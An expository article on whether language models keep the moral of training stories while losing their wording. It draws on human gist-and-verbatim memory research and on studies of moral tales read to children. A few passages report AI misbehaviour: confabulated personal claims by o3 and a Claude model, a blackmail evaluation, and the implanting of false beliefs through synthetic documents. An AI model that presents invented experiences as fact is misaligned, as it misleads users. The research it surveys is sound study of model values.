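# Gist and verbatim memory in how language models absorb values from stories

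## The question, and how a language model learns from a story

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one word at a time. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, including stories such as novels, film subtitles and fables. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups deliberately trained models on stories and found that the models behaved differently afterwards, even in conversations unrelated to fiction. Those results suggest the hypothesis that language models retain stories much as people do. People often remember the point of a story long after they have forgotten its wording. A language model might likewise retain a story's moral as a general disposition, lose most of the wording, and invent plausible episodes when asked which stories it learned from.

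A made-up fable helps to separate the parts of this:

> A miller sold a widow two sacks of flour, and after she had gone he counted four silver coins where there should have been three. He shut the mill, though customers were waiting, and walked to her village in the rain. She had not noticed the mistake. He gave her back the coin and got home after dark.

Suppose a developer trains a model on this fable along with many other texts, and later checks how the fable affected it. When a user asks for a letter to a supplier who delivered twelve laptops but billed for ten, the model might point out the error in its draft, which would be honest conduct in a situation with no mill or widow. Given the fable's first sentence, the model might supply the other three word for word. It might instead be unable to do that, but still answer correctly that the miller walked through the rain. Or, when asked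 for a story about honesty from its training, it might offer one about a baker who finds a ring in the dough and returns it to its owner, even though no such story was in the training text.

Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) released a training dataset of this kind, *TF1-EN-3M*, with three million machine-written moral fables. They reported that the best generator they tried cost about 13.5 cents per thousand fables.

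### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis combines three claims: that the lesson carries over to new situations, that the model loses the wording, and that it invents episodes on request. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true. No published experiment appears to have tested all three on the same stories in the same model, so the evidence is piecemeal, and it helps to have a separate term for each claim.

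Verbatim memory is the retention of a text's exact wording or surface detail. Gist is the meaning kept apart from the wording, and it ranges from the sense of a single sentence to the moral of a whole story. Both terms come from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of human memory. An episode is a specific story or an event in it, including who did what, where, and how it ended. A model could know the episode of the miller's walk without being able to reproduce any of the fable's sentences. It could also know the moral without knowing any episode, which is the case the hypothesis concerns.

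Crossing the lesson with the episode gives four possible outcomes for the miller fable.

| | The model can recover the episode | The model cannot recover the episode |
|---|---|---|
| **It learned the lesson** | The letter points out the billing error, and the model can also report that a miller walked to a widow's village to return a coin. | The letter points out the billing error. Asked for the fable, the model either has nothing to offer or makes one up. |
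| **It did not learn the lesson** | The model retells the miller's walk correctly, then drafts a letter that keeps quiet about two laptops. | Letter and answers look like those of a model that never trained on the fable. |

Developers have a practical reason to worry that a model might learn to recite a text about its values without acting on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave this warning in *Teaching Claude Why*, where they trained models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In their experiments, the models that recalled the facts better also tended to do better on open-ended questions and on a test of blackmail. This counts somewhat against the idea that a model keeps the lesson of a text while losing the details. But the training set contained many documents about one subject, and a model can know a subject well without being able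 to recover any single document about it.

An invented fable doesn't by itself show that a model ever learned the original. A model that never trained on the fable of the miller can also produce the one about the baker and the ring, because language models write fables well. The invention is informative only if the same model also acts on the original's lesson and a comparison model trained without that fable doesn't.

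Such an invention is called a confabulation, meaning a fluent, specific and false account of something supposedly remembered, given without intent to deceive. Intent is harder to judge in a network than in a patient. For a network, the condition means that the false account comes from the same process that would produce a true one, with no instruction or reward for misleading anyone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples unrelated to fables. OpenAI's model o3 has described running code on a MacBook Pro of its own, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie.

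### Predicting the next word

Everything a model gets from the miller fable during ordinary text training, it gets by predicting the fable's words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" as their example. Given those words, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one): say 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". The text then reveals the true next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". Over a passage of T tokens, training minimizes the average:

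L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that makes the words in that batch more probable.

This formula measures only how well the model predicts the wording and has no term for honesty. When the model reaches "four silver coins", a poor guess at "four" produces a large loss and so a large change to the weights, while "back" is easy to predict after "He gave her" and adds very little loss. If anything, training changes the weights most for the arbitrary details that, under the hypothesis, the model should lose.

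There is reason to expect the moral to outlast these details. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes training a model as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A compressor gains most from patterns that recur. The fourth coin appears in only one fable, so remembering it doesn't help the model predict anything else in the data. But characters tend to return what isn't theirs in thousands of fables, so adjusting the weights to capture that pattern lowers the loss again and again. A single fable is also a tiny part of the training data. Jurafsky and Martin describe an open training collection, Dolma, that has three trillion tokens, so a hundred-token fable would be one part in thirty billion.

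This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that a text that appears many times is itself a recurring pattern. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. The more often a passage occurs in training, the easier it is to get the model to reproduce it. So the claim that wording is lost can only apply to texts that appear rarely in training. The second weakness is more serious. Learning that fictional millers return coins makes a model better at predicting fables, but whether it also leads the model to write a letter telling a supplier about two unbilled laptops is a separate, empirical question.

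*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports some evidence that, as an image generator memorizes a single picture, recall of the gist and recall of exact detail can emerge at different stages of the same process. It also reports that pushing further towards exact recall can make the memory less reusable. These findings don't show whether the same is true of text.

### Weights and context

A model can also get a story from its context, the text it is currently processing. If a user pastes the miller fable into a conversation, the model can quote it perfectly and discuss its moral. But prompting does not change the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin stress, so the pasted fable is no longer available to the model once the conversation ends. A test of what a model learned from the fable in training has to keep the fable out of the context, including any text a search tool might fetch.

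The two routes differ in strength as well as in duration. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models given a false fact in their context with models that had each learned one false fact by training on 10,000 documents. The belief from context gave way more easily when someone argued against it over several turns.

### From pretraining to the Assistant

Developers train a language model in several stages, and a story can enter at more than one of them. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, with next-word prediction as the only task. It produces the base model, which continues any document a user gives it. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often sample conversations. Midtraining has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers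 a workable one: a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more specialized data than pretraining, with a dataset smaller than pretraining's but larger than fine-tuning's. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, people or programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't require stories, but it can strengthen or weaken the effects of earlier ones.

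The later stages produce the character that users meet. Developers format the training text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and train the model to write helpful lines for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character in something like a story, distinct from the network that generates it, much as a novelist is distinct from the people in the novel. A network can therefore learn to write honest and dishonest millers without affecting the character that answers a user's request for a letter. For the lesson to carry over as the hypothesis proposes, it has to affect the Assistant.

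Many experiments that put new material into a model use synthetic document fine-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on machine-written texts that resemble ordinary documents, such as news articles, textbook passages or stories, rather than on sample chats. Kutasov and colleagues apply it to a base model, then add a small amount of ordinary chat training so that the model can hold a conversation. Some researchers use the same kind of document but call the stage midtraining, so the boundary between the two is blurry. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold facts implanted this way and found that the method often, but not always, produces genuine belief.

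### What counts as a value

"Value" here means only a disposition, which researchers measure by what the model chooses from a set of options and what it writes when it can answer freely. Naming the moral of the miller fable on request doesn't show that a model has that disposition. *MORABLES* (2025), a test that pairs fables with their morals, found that even large models relied partly on memorized material when they should have inferred the moral, so a correct answer on that test may be recited from memory.

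Asking a model to describe its own values isn't enough either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points to evidence that language models' stated preferences can differ from their actual choices, as people's can. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, forced choices between conflicting options, and spontaneous answers across 5,144 situations. A model's value profile carried over fairly well from its ratings to its forced choices, but less well to its spontaneous answers. An experiment that reports only forced choices therefore measures at most part of a value.

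Even consistent choices can fit several values at once. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which the Assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. That preference fits a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a view about cheese. Before this fine-tuning, the first copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the second on documents that explained them by American culture. More questions about cheese could not have distinguished the copies, but on new subjects the first favored cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

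### Four kinds of measurement

In the strictest test of verbatim memory, exact continuation, a researcher gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, for instance, ask for the last 50 tokens of a document and count only a perfect match. Extraction means getting a model to output a passage of its training text, exactly or almost exactly.

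A model that fails at extraction may still carry a trace of the text, which a researcher can detect by comparing probabilities. The researcher takes a true sentence and a lure, a test item that fits the meaning of the training text but never appeared in it, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. For the fable, the lure could have the miller count five coins where there should have been four. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so some sentences are more probable from the start because they are short or common. To make the comparison fair, the researcher subtracts any gap that existed before training.

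Questions about events, such as what the miller found and what he did about it, test whether a model remembers the episode, whatever the wording. But a model that has never met the fable will probably guess that the miller returned the coin, since that is how such stories go. The rain and the number of coins are harder to guess, so they make better questions than the ending. *ANIMASK* (2026) also had to account for guessing, because it needed stories that its models had never seen. It did not count a predicted ending as memory when the ending followed the convention of the genre, and it replaced one story because any model could guess the characters' names.

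Conduct has to be tested on situations that did not appear in training, which is called a held-out test. For a model trained on the miller's story, the supplier's invoice could be that test. *Story Imprinting* (2026) uses its title as the name for the Assistant's adoption of traits from characters in stories. In one of its main tests, none of the twelve advice scenarios appeared among the training situations. A held-out test also needs a comparison model with the same amount of training on stories that lack the trait, because many models would tell the supplier about the laptops anyway.

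## Wording and meaning in human memory

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking English readers to retell "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale about a young man who joins a war party and realizes that his companions are ghosts. He asked some of them to retell it again weeks, months or years later. Their versions became shorter and more English. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts often disappeared or got a rational explanation. Bartlett inferred that people rebuild a story from a general impression of it, helped by what they already know about how things usually go. He called this organized background knowledge a schema.

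Bartlett gave examples instead of scores, and a reader who writes "boat" may still remember that the story had a canoe. Later researchers addressed this by having people recognize sentences instead of producing them. In 1967, Jacqueline Sachs had people listen to recorded passages, including one about the invention of the telescope. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and judged whether it matched one from the passage. In one original sentence, someone sent a letter to Galileo. One altered version changed the word order but kept the meaning, while in another Galileo sent the letter. When tested immediately after the original sentence, listeners noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables, or about half a minute of listening, they detected changes in word order at close to chance but still noticed changes in meaning.

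Walter Kintsch and three colleagues (1990) measured how memory for a text fades over days. Their participants read short texts about everyday routines and then judged whether test sentences had appeared in them. Some of these sentences were taken from the text, some paraphrased it, some stated things a reader would infer, and others were new. Readers need to remember the exact wording to tell an original sentence from its paraphrase, but only what the text stated to tell a paraphrase from an inference, and only the situation it described to tell an inference from a new sentence. After four days, memory for the wording was gone, memory for the text's statements had weakened, and memory for the situation had hardly declined.

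### Two traces instead of one

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, the psychologists who developed fuzzy-trace theory, proposed that a person who hears a sentence stores two records of it in parallel, a verbatim trace of the wording and a gist trace of the meaning. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, count even the font, color and surrounding context as part of the verbatim trace. People retrieve the two traces separately and lose access to the verbatim trace sooner. Many psycholinguists once thought instead that people extract the meaning from the words and then discard the words, which is a natural reading of the results above.

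The trace someone retrieves depends partly on the cue. Seeing the original item again tends to bring back its verbatim trace, while a new item with the same meaning is a better cue for the gist. Testing people early or telling them to go by exact wording also favors the verbatim trace, while a long delay favors the gist.

The gist of a word list can be more or less general, just as a story's can. In *Statistical Structures Underlying Quantum Mechanics and Social Science*, Wright uses the theory as an example and imagines people studying the words HORSE, COW, DOG, APPLE, BANANA and PEAR. One person might store the gist as "animals" and "fruits", while another might store it as "domestic animals" and "edible plants".

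The claim that people store wording and meaning in parallel makes predictions that the extract-and-discard view does not. It predicts that people sometimes store meaning without wording, and there is evidence that they do. If an experimenter flashes "doctor" too briefly for anyone to register it, people still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards. The claim also predicts that people store only the surface form of nonsense syllables, which have no meaning. People sometimes falsely recognize syllables that resemble the ones they studied, but these errors don't last, whereas errors based on meaning do.

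Studies of children's memory for sentences provided a more direct test. The general form of the task comes from Paris and Carter (1973), whose materials appear in *Inferences at encoding vs. retrieval*. They told second- and fifth-graders that a bird is inside a cage, that the cage is under a table, and that the bird is yellow. They did not tell the children that the bird is under the table, though this follows from the first two sentences. Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, gave children sentences about spatial and linear relationships and tested them immediately and again after a week. Each test sentence was true or false, used the original or new wording, and stated a premise or an inference.

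When Reyna and Kiernan told the children to accept only sentences they had heard word for word, recognition of the premises was statistically independent of false recognition of the true inferences. For example, if 80 of 100 children correctly accept the sentence about the cage and 50 wrongly accept the one about the bird being under the table, independence means that half of each group makes the mistake, 40 of the 80 who accepted the premise and 10 of the 20 who didn't. If children worked out the inference from their memory of the premise, the mistake should be more common among the 80.

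Independence alone would be weak evidence, since a noisy test can also fail to find a connection. But the theory also predicts when a connection should appear, and in which direction. When Reyna and Kiernan told children to go by meaning, the two kinds of recognition became positively related. The same happened after a week's delay, when the children presumably had little but gist to rely on. In experiments that strengthened verbatim memory through repetition and quick testing, the relation turned negative, because a child who remembers the exact sentence can use it to reject a paraphrase. It's hard to explain how the same sentences could produce all three patterns if gist is just what remains of a decaying verbatim memory.

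### How an accurate gist produces a false memory

In fuzzy-trace theory, the two traces have opposite effects when someone is tested on a lure. Liu and Brainerd give the example of a person who studied *pine*, *oak* and *willow* and is then tested on *maple*. The verbatim trace supports rejecting *maple*, because the person can recall the studied words and it wasn't one of them. The gist trace ("the names of a few trees") supports accepting it. So the risk of a false memory is greatest when the gist trace is strong and the verbatim trace is weak or can't be retrieved.

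Psychologists have studied this mostly with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott lists, which James Deese devised in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. Participants study perhaps twelve or fifteen words, such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake* and *dream*, all strongly associated with a word missing from the list, here *sleep*. They then say which words they remember. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites a rate of 81% for false recognition of the missing word, close to the rate for words that were on a list. When asked, many participants say they remember the missing word being presented rather than only feeling that it was there, an experience called phantom recollection. They can say this as often as they do for studied words, in one case 58% of the time.

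Since gist fades more slowly, the theory also predicts that a false memory can outlast a true one. Right after study, people accept a real item largely because of its fragile verbatim trace, but they accept a lure because of the longer-lasting gist. Brainerd, Reyna and Brandse (1995), in *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?*, reported data consistent with this prediction in three experiments with five- and eight-year-olds. By the same reasoning, other things being equal, a witness with a true memory should be less consistent across interviews than one with a false memory. Delay can also matter over much shorter spans. In the 2026 study *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, the length of the retention interval had opposite effects on true and false recognition.

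The evidence on age is less consistent. Both kinds of memory improve as children grow up, but gist memory develops more slowly and for longer, so adults should sometimes make more meaning-based errors than children. Liu and Brainerd say that researchers have reported many cases of this. But for false recognition of inferences, Ibbotson et al. (2012) list some studies that found an increase with age, some that found no difference, and some, including Reyna and Kiernan's, that found a decrease.

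Schooler's (1998) commentary, *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, explains how the theory could accommodate all three. A stronger gist makes older children more likely to accept a lure, a stronger verbatim memory makes them more likely to reject it, and the test conditions determine which effect is stronger. But if researchers infer which trace the children used from the conditions of the experiment, they can explain almost any age trend after the fact. They need a way to measure the contributions of gist and verbatim memory separately.

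### Measuring the two contributions

Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999), in *Conjoint Recognition*, proposed such a method. Three groups of people study the same material and then take a test containing studied items, new items related to them in meaning, and new unrelated items. Each group follows a different instruction. Group 1 should accept only studied items, group 2 should accept only the new related items, and group 3 should accept both.

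Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, describe the original model as a tree of possible mental steps. When tested on a studied word, a person retrieves its verbatim trace with probability Vₜ and knows it was on the list, so groups 1 and 3 accept it and group 2 rejects it. If that fails, the person retrieves the gist with probability Gₜ. The meaning then seems familiar, but the person can't tell whether this exact word was on the list. Brainerd and colleagues assumed that people in this state say yes whatever the question is, so all three groups accept the word. If both retrievals fail, the person guesses yes with probability b₁, b₂ or b₃, depending on the group.

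For a related new word, Vᵣ is the probability that it brings back the verbatim trace of the studied word it resembles. The person can then tell that the new word wasn't on the list, so group 1 rejects it and groups 2 and 3 accept it. Gᵣ is the probability of retrieving the gist when this fails. The chance that each group accepts each kind of word is then:

| | Group 1: accept only studied | Group 2: accept only related | Group 3: accept both |
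|---|---|---|---|
| **Studied** | Vₜ + (1 − Vₜ)Gₜ + (1 − Vₜ)(1 − Gₜ)b₁ | (1 − Vₜ)Gₜ + (1 − Vₜ)(1 − Gₜ)b₂ | Vₜ + (1 − Vₜ)Gₜ + (1 − Vₜ)(1 − Gₜ)b₃ |
| **Related** | (1 − Vᵣ)Gᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)b₁ | Vᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)Gᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)b₂ | Vᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)Gᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)b₃ |
| **Unrelated** | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |

An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Stahl and Klauer used pairs of words for the same occupation, such as *barber* and *hairdresser*, so let people study *barber* and words like it, and later test them on *barber*, *hairdresser* and the unrelated *pilot*. Suppose they accept each kind of word at these rates:

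| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Studied (*barber*)** | 82% | 32% | 82% |
| **Related (*hairdresser*)** | 48% | 73% | 73% |
| **Unrelated (*pilot*)** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row gives the guessing rate, which is 0.10 in every group. Because guessing is equal, the formulas for a studied word in groups 1 and 2 differ only by Vₜ, so Vₜ = 0.82 − 0.32 = 0.50. Group 2's 32% comes from the half of cases in which verbatim retrieval failed, so the acceptance rate within those cases is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. Some of those acceptances are guesses, and solving Gₜ + (1 − Gₜ) × 0.10 = 0.64 gives Gₜ = 0.60. Group 1's 82% acceptance rate for studied words therefore consists of 50 percentage points from verbatim memory, 30 from gist and 2 from guessing.

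The calculation for related words is the same. Vᵣ is 0.73 − 0.48 = 0.25, and 0.48 / 0.75 is again 0.64, so Gᵣ is also 0.60. These estimates don't use group 3's answers for studied and related words, so those answers can test the model. The model predicts 82% and 73%, and rates far from those would count against it. It has seven unknowns and nine observed rates, so it can fail to fit the data.

After a week in this example, group 1 accepts 73% of the studied words and 64% of the related ones. An ordinary recognition test would have only this group, so it would show that people had become less accurate but not why. Group 2 accepts 48% and 64%, respectively. With guessing still at 10%, the same steps give Vₜ = 0.25 and Vᵣ = 0, and both gist values remain 0.60. Verbatim memory now accounts for 25 of the 73 percentage points for studied words, and gist accounts for 45.

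Wright considers the extreme case of perfect gist memory and no verbatim memory. A person in this state accepts *hairdresser* as a studied word when asked about studied words, and as a new related word when asked about new related words. These answers contradict each other, but Wright reports that real data approach this pattern when the gist is strong and the delay is long. He also tries a milder version on his readers, using the sentence "I was a math major in college" early in the paper and asking several pages later whether he had written "I majored in math at college".

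The method also relies on two weak assumptions, that gist leads to a yes in every group and that the three groups go through the same mental steps despite their different instructions. Stahl and Klauer note that the instruction for group 2 is confusing, and in their own earlier work a few college students struggled with it, although experimenters have used the method with five-year-olds. In their simplified version, a single group sorts every item as studied, related or new, which removes the first assumption. An extra parameter captures how a person with only the gist chooses between "studied" and "related".

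Stahl and Klauer tested experimentally whether these parameters measure what their names suggest. Presenting words repeatedly raised Vₜ but didn't change either gist parameter. Studying more members of a category raised both gist parameters. Testing a related word right after the studied word it resembled, such as *couch* after *sofa*, affected only Vᵣ. Liu and Brainerd reviewed 26 articles with 176 experimental conditions and judged the simplified version valid for separating the two kinds of memory, though its format makes it harder for people to use verbatim memory to reject a lure.

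The original equations do not include phantom recollection, because in them gist produces only a feeling of familiarity. Brainerd et al. (2001), in *Conjoint recognition and phantom recollection*, developed a way to estimate it from people's answers on the word lists, without asking them to describe their experience. In Liu and Brainerd's extended model, a lure can retrieve a gist so strong that the person seems to recall seeing the lure itself. Someone in that state accepts the lure in groups 1 and 3 but rejects it in group 2, as if it had been on the list. Another new parameter covers the opposite mistake, in which a studied word brings back a different studied word and the person wrongly concludes that the first word is new.

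### Rival explanations

Schema theory, which began with Bartlett, is the oldest alternative. Its strong form holds that people keep the meaning of a story and fill in the rest from general knowledge. Brainerd and Reyna reply that people who remembered this way could never reject a sentence that had the right meaning but the wrong words, and people often do. Few schema theorists may have held the strong form. Schooler points out that Brainerd and Reyna cite a 1983 review by Alba and Hasher as an example of it, although that review concluded that people remember far more detail than schema theory would allow.

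A large experiment on stories suggests that each side is right about a different task. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, used eight first-person stories of 18 to 130 clauses, most of them written by a language model on the pattern of real spoken anecdotes. About 200 people read each story online. Half of them retold it, and the language model GPT-4 scored which clauses they had recalled. The other half saw ten clauses, some from the story and some plausible lures, and said which ones had been in it. To correct for guessing, the researchers estimated the share of clauses that people retained as

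(hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If readers accept 80% of true clauses and 20% of lures, for instance, they have retained 75% of the clauses. This correction treats every accepted lure as a guess, though fuzzy-trace theory would attribute some of those acceptances to gist. The formula therefore estimates memory for the particular clauses and excludes what readers could infer from the general sense of the story.

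Both retention and recall grew roughly in proportion to a story's length. But with the longest story, some people summarized, covering several clauses in one, and GPT-4 often scored all of those clauses as recalled. When the researchers instead counted the clauses people actually produced, recall no longer grew in proportion to length. Together, the clauses that most people recalled usually made a good summary of the story. People were more likely to recall a clause if its meaning was closer to that of the whole story, with a correlation of 0.8 for a 19-clause story and 0.58 for a 32-clause story.

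The researchers then shuffled the clauses so that the story made little sense. Recall dropped sharply, and what people did recall tended to follow the order of the original story, which they had never seen. They were reconstructing the story, much as Bartlett described. But they recognized individual clauses practically as well as before. So people seem to store the details even when a story makes little sense, and to rely on its meaning when they retell it. That fits poorly with the strong form of schema theory. The experiment doesn't show how long the details last, since the researchers did not follow people's memory over days as Kintsch and colleagues did.

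The main competing explanation for the word-list results is activation-monitoring theory, which *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* explains with a network of linked concepts. When someone hears *bed*, activation spreads to neighboring concepts, including *sleep*. After a dozen such words, *sleep* is highly active although nobody has said it. At the test, the person has to work out whether the activation came from hearing the word or only from thinking of it, and a failure of this monitoring produces the false memory. The word lists are poorly suited to deciding between the theories because words such as *bed* and *rest* are associated with *sleep* and also close to it in meaning.

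Brainerd and Reyna's side argues mainly from other findings. They say activation should fade, yet meaning-based false memories stay stable over time. They also think association alone can't explain how people apply what they have learned to quite different cases. In experiments on age, adults usually make more errors than children on these lists. When experimenters encouraged eleven-year-olds and young adults to connect the meanings of the words, the age difference disappeared, and a conjoint recognition analysis indicated greater reliance on gist. These results favor a role for meaning but don't rule out activation, and *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* describes the two accounts as not mutually exclusive.

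A simpler theory is that each item has a single memory strength, and people say they recognize an item whenever its strength is high enough. A lure gets some strength from its resemblance to what they studied. A delay should then weaken memory for studied words and lures together, so the theory has trouble explaining findings in which true recognition falls while false recognition rises. Its defenders could answer that people become less strict as their memory fades, but then people should also accept more unrelated words, which experimenters can check. *Deep distortions in faces and places*, a 2025 study of memory for real-world facts, used several related types of test item. If a single strength determined people's answers, how often they accepted one type should have predicted how often they accepted the others, but it did not once the researchers had controlled for other influences.

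Schooler disputes what counts as a false memory. Someone who accepts *sleep* after studying *bed* and *rest* is relying on an accurate memory that lacks detail, so Schooler calls it fuzzy rather than false. By contrast, people who report seeing a wrong detail that an experimenter suggested after the event may have acquired a new, false memory. In these cases the conflict is between a true memory and a false one rather than between gist and wording, and Schooler argues that fuzzy-trace theory predicts little that other theories don't.

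Source monitoring, or judging where a memory or belief came from, seems to fit such cases better. According to *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, people tend to attribute a memory to real experience when it has the qualities of a correct recollection, and to imagination when it contains traces of their own thinking. A witness who reports the suggested detail may therefore remember the suggestion quite well and be wrong only about where it came from.

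## What human readers keep from a moral tale

The idea that language models retain stories much as people do rests on the assumption that people get the moral. The evidence that gist outlasts wording mostly concerns words, sentences and short texts, and a story's moral is harder to grasp than the sense of a sentence. A reader of the miller fable might remember what he did with the coin, be able to explain that the story is about honesty, or hand back the money the next time a cashier gives too much change. Advocates of character education often assume that these go together, so that children who hear moral stories learn the lessons and become better people. The psychologist Narvaez (2002) compared this assumption with research on how people understand texts and called it questionable.

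### Recognizing the moral

In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) tested 50 third graders (average age eight and a half), 54 fifth graders (nearly eleven) and 28 adults. They wrote four stories, including one in which a girl called Kim gets too much change at a gas station and doesn't keep it. The children read each story while listening to a recording, then answered ten true-or-false questions about it, such as whether some boxes fell in the store. Next they read four new paragraph-long stories and chose the one with the same moral. The right answer had different characters and events, while each wrong answer shared the original's events, characters or setting but had a different moral.

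Someone choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. The adults were right 91% of the time, the fifth graders 45%, and the third graders 11%. The third graders did worse than chance because they preferred the story with the same events, which suggests that they understood the task but matched the stories on the wrong feature.

Participants did better when the researchers put the moral into words. For Kim's story, they chose two messages from a list of seven. Two were correct, including that you shouldn't keep what isn't yours, even from strangers. Of the third graders, 22% chose both, compared with about 5% expected by chance, but only 14% picked the new story that matched Kim's. So at least some children recognized the moral when it was stated but not in another story.

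The differences between age groups remained when the researchers adjusted for scores on the true-or-false questions, so poor memory for the plot doesn't explain them. The difference between the two groups of children also remained when the researchers adjusted for standardized reading scores. A child can therefore remember the episode and miss the lesson, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis proposes for language models. Narvaez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the younger children didn't notice the moral, noticed it but forgot it, or noticed it but failed to generalize it.

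In this experiment, the "correct" moral was the one the authors intended, and the adults took part partly to confirm it. Some of the wrong messages were also lessons a reader could take from Kim's story, for example, that you might get caught if you keep the money. A child who chose that message had still extracted a gist, though not the one the authors intended.

Adults also differ in what they take from a story. Narvaez and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which people read stories containing moral arguments of varying sophistication and later recalled them. Those who scored higher on a test of moral judgment remembered more of the sophisticated arguments but were also more likely to add ones that weren't in the text. Narvaez (1999) gives the extreme example of a 16-year-old in Omaha who had carried out nine drive-by shootings in a year and saw the films *South Central* and *Boyz n the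 Hood* as affirming his way of life. Most viewers take them as warnings against it.

### Acting on the moral

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether stories make children more honest by putting 268 Canadian children aged three to seven in a situation where they might want to lie. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what toys were on it from their sounds, such as a duck's quack. The experimenter then put out a toy whose sound gave no clue to what it was, told the child not to peek, and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked.

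When the experimenter came back, she read the child a story. The control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", and the others heard "Pinocchio", "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" or "George Washington and the Cherry Tree". Pinocchio's nose grows when he lies, and in this version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" the wolf eats the boy. Young Washington admits that he cut down his father's tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. The experimenter then asked the child about peeking.

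Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to reduce lying, but only the Washington story did so significantly. Among the children who had peeked, the odds of lying were about a third as high for those who heard that story as for those in the control group. That makes the effect sound larger than it was, because odds can fall much faster than the share of children who lie. Lee and colleagues put the drop in lying at about 18% and called it modest.

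Lee and colleagues suspected that the George Washington story worked because it shows honesty being rewarded. In a second experiment, they read 60 other children a version in which George lies, his father finds out, and he loses his ax. Lying after this version did not differ significantly from lying after "The Tortoise and the Hare". This supports their explanation only indirectly, since they compared each version with the control story rather than with the other version. The procedure may also be a problem. In the first experiment, the experimenter told children to be like George Washington and tell the truth. Lee and colleagues describe the second procedure as identical apart from the story, so these children may have heard the same request after a story in which he lied.

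The instructions also make it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the story alone. Before asking about peeking, the experimenter asked every child whether it was OK to tell lies, and then told those who had heard a moral story to be like Washington or not to be like Pinocchio or the boy. The test followed within minutes, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

Later research supports part of the result. Russell and Cain, in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, cite a 2016 study by Talwar and colleagues that also found more truth-telling after stories in which an honest character fared well, but not after stories in which a dishonest one fared badly. But they also cite a 2020 study by Yao and Enright in which Chinese children gave away more stickers after stories about generosity, whether the character fared well or badly. The advantage of showing a reward may therefore depend on the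 children's culture or the behavior being taught.

### Human and animal characters

The characters may matter as well. Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea read children aged four to six a picture book about sharing, with either its original animal characters or human ones. According to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, children who heard the human version shared more after the reading than before it, while those who heard the animal version shared less. Most children said that the animals lacked human characteristics. Among those who heard the animal version, the children who saw the animals as humanlike shared more. The researchers suggested that the others might not have seen the animals as similar to themselves.

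Russell and Cain tried to reproduce this with 179 children aged three to seven at rural schools in England. They used the same pictures but made four books, one for each combination of human or animal characters with a story about sharing or being busy. This let them separate the effect of the characters from that of the theme. Before and after the story, each child received ten stickers and could anonymously give some to other children at the school.

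On average, the children gave away 2.0 stickers before the story and 2.5 after it. The increase was largest for the human story about sharing, at almost one sticker, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the other three books. But children varied so much in how many they gave that this difference wasn't statistically significant. The sharing theme had a significant effect in only one of three analyses, and there it was barely significant (p = 0.046). About 40% of the children gave nothing after the story.

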